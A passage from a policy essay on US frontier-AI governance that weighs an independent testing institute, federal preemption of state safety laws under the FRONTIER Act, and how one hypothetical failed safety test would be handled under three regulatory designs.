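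This separation may also have a legal advantage, because even after *Slaughter*, Congress might be able to protect the institute's head from dismissal. The institute would need a legal right to test the models. Otherwise it would depend on the developers' goodwill, as Britain's institute does. It would also need to publish its main findings within a fixed time. Separating the institute from the regulator would achieve little if the regulator could delay publication indefinitely on grounds of national security.

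An institute like this could become timid about publishing if Congress cut its budget after an unpopular result, or overcautious if people blamed it only for the dangers it missed. It would also be useless in an emergency if the regulator ignored it. Keeping the two separate makes a bad decision easier to see, but someone else still has to correct it.

### State law beside federal law

State governments can correct some federal mistakes because the President cannot dismiss their officials. California, New York and Illinois already have frontier-safety laws. The *Section-by-Section Summary* (Office of Rep. Lori Trahan, 2026) lists all three, including Illinois's SB 315, as targets of the FRONTIER Act's limits on state power. The Act would stop states from imposing their own requirements on developers for catastrophic-risk disclosure, auditing or incident reporting. States could still enforce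 general laws and regulate how people use AI.

Companies reasonably object to having to file different reports on the same model in fifty states. Congress could address this by setting a minimum standard and letting states go further, but then the strictest large state might in effect make rules for the whole country. Trahan's revised bill would set such a minimum, overriding only state laws weaker than the federal one. Anthropic (2026) says in its June policy framework that states should keep full authority unless there is a strong federal law. Its draft bill would override some state laws on disclosure, outside evaluation and incident reporting.

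Bullock (*Congress Should Do Something*, 2026) thinks the Great American AI Act, an earlier federal proposal, is the best safety framework yet but would do more harm than good because it overrides state laws so broadly. His objection is especially strong when one cabinet member makes the federal decision, because if anyone captures that official, a state law may be the only law left that someone else can enforce.

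The original FRONTIER Act lets state attorneys general request verifiers' reports and sue developers that break the bill's rules. But if the US Attorney General sues the same company over the same violations, the state's case must stop until the federal one ends. A federal government that wanted to protect a developer could therefore sue it and then proceed slowly.

### One test result under three designs

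Suppose testers find that in 4 of 200 attempts, a new model's safeguards fail and it helps plan a cyberattack on a power grid. With so few attempts, the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from 0.5% to 5%. The developer has promised investors a launch this month, and the White House wants the model for the armed forces. Both say the test was unrealistic, which might be true.

In a Department of Artificial Intelligence, the testers would report to the official who approves models. Their manager could order more tests until the average looked better, or describe the failures as minor before the Secretary saw them. Even if the Secretary saw the unaltered result, he could accept the developer's explanation, knowing that the President could dismiss him for refusing. The expert board might object, but only if the department showed it the result. Approval is a definite act, so a court could review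 it if the law let someone other than the developer sue, although the model might already be in use by then.

In Hassabis's industry body, the developer could release the model despite a failed test as long as testing remained voluntary. Once testing was compulsory, competitors might want the body to enforce the tests out of self-interest, which could help keep a dangerous model off the market. But they might also expect their own next models to fail and prefer to relax the standard for everyone. Hassabis wants the body to update its tests perhaps every quarter, so the board could drop the failed test as outdated without saying that the model had passed. If the board did enforce the test, a federal supervisor with power over its decisions could overrule it, and the President could dismiss the supervisor.

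Under the FRONTIER Act, the verifier would first have to decide whether the result revealed an imminent catastrophic risk. If it decided there was no such risk, perhaps because it wanted to keep its client, it could list the problem as a weakness in its next regular report. The public might not see even an edited version of that report until 30 days after the developer received it. If the verifier decided there was such a risk, it would have to refer the matter to the Secretary within 72 hours, but he would not have to reply. The bill requires him to tell Congress about the orders he issues but not about the referrals he turns down, and a court would probably refuse to review his inaction.

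A state attorney general who had asked for the verifier's reports would learn of the referral, and could sue if the release broke the developer's own safety framework. But the developer might have changed the framework before the release, since it would have up to 30 days after a change to publish its reasons. Congress could close part of this gap by requiring the Secretary, who could still allow the release, to answer every referral in a signed statement sent to Congress and the states.
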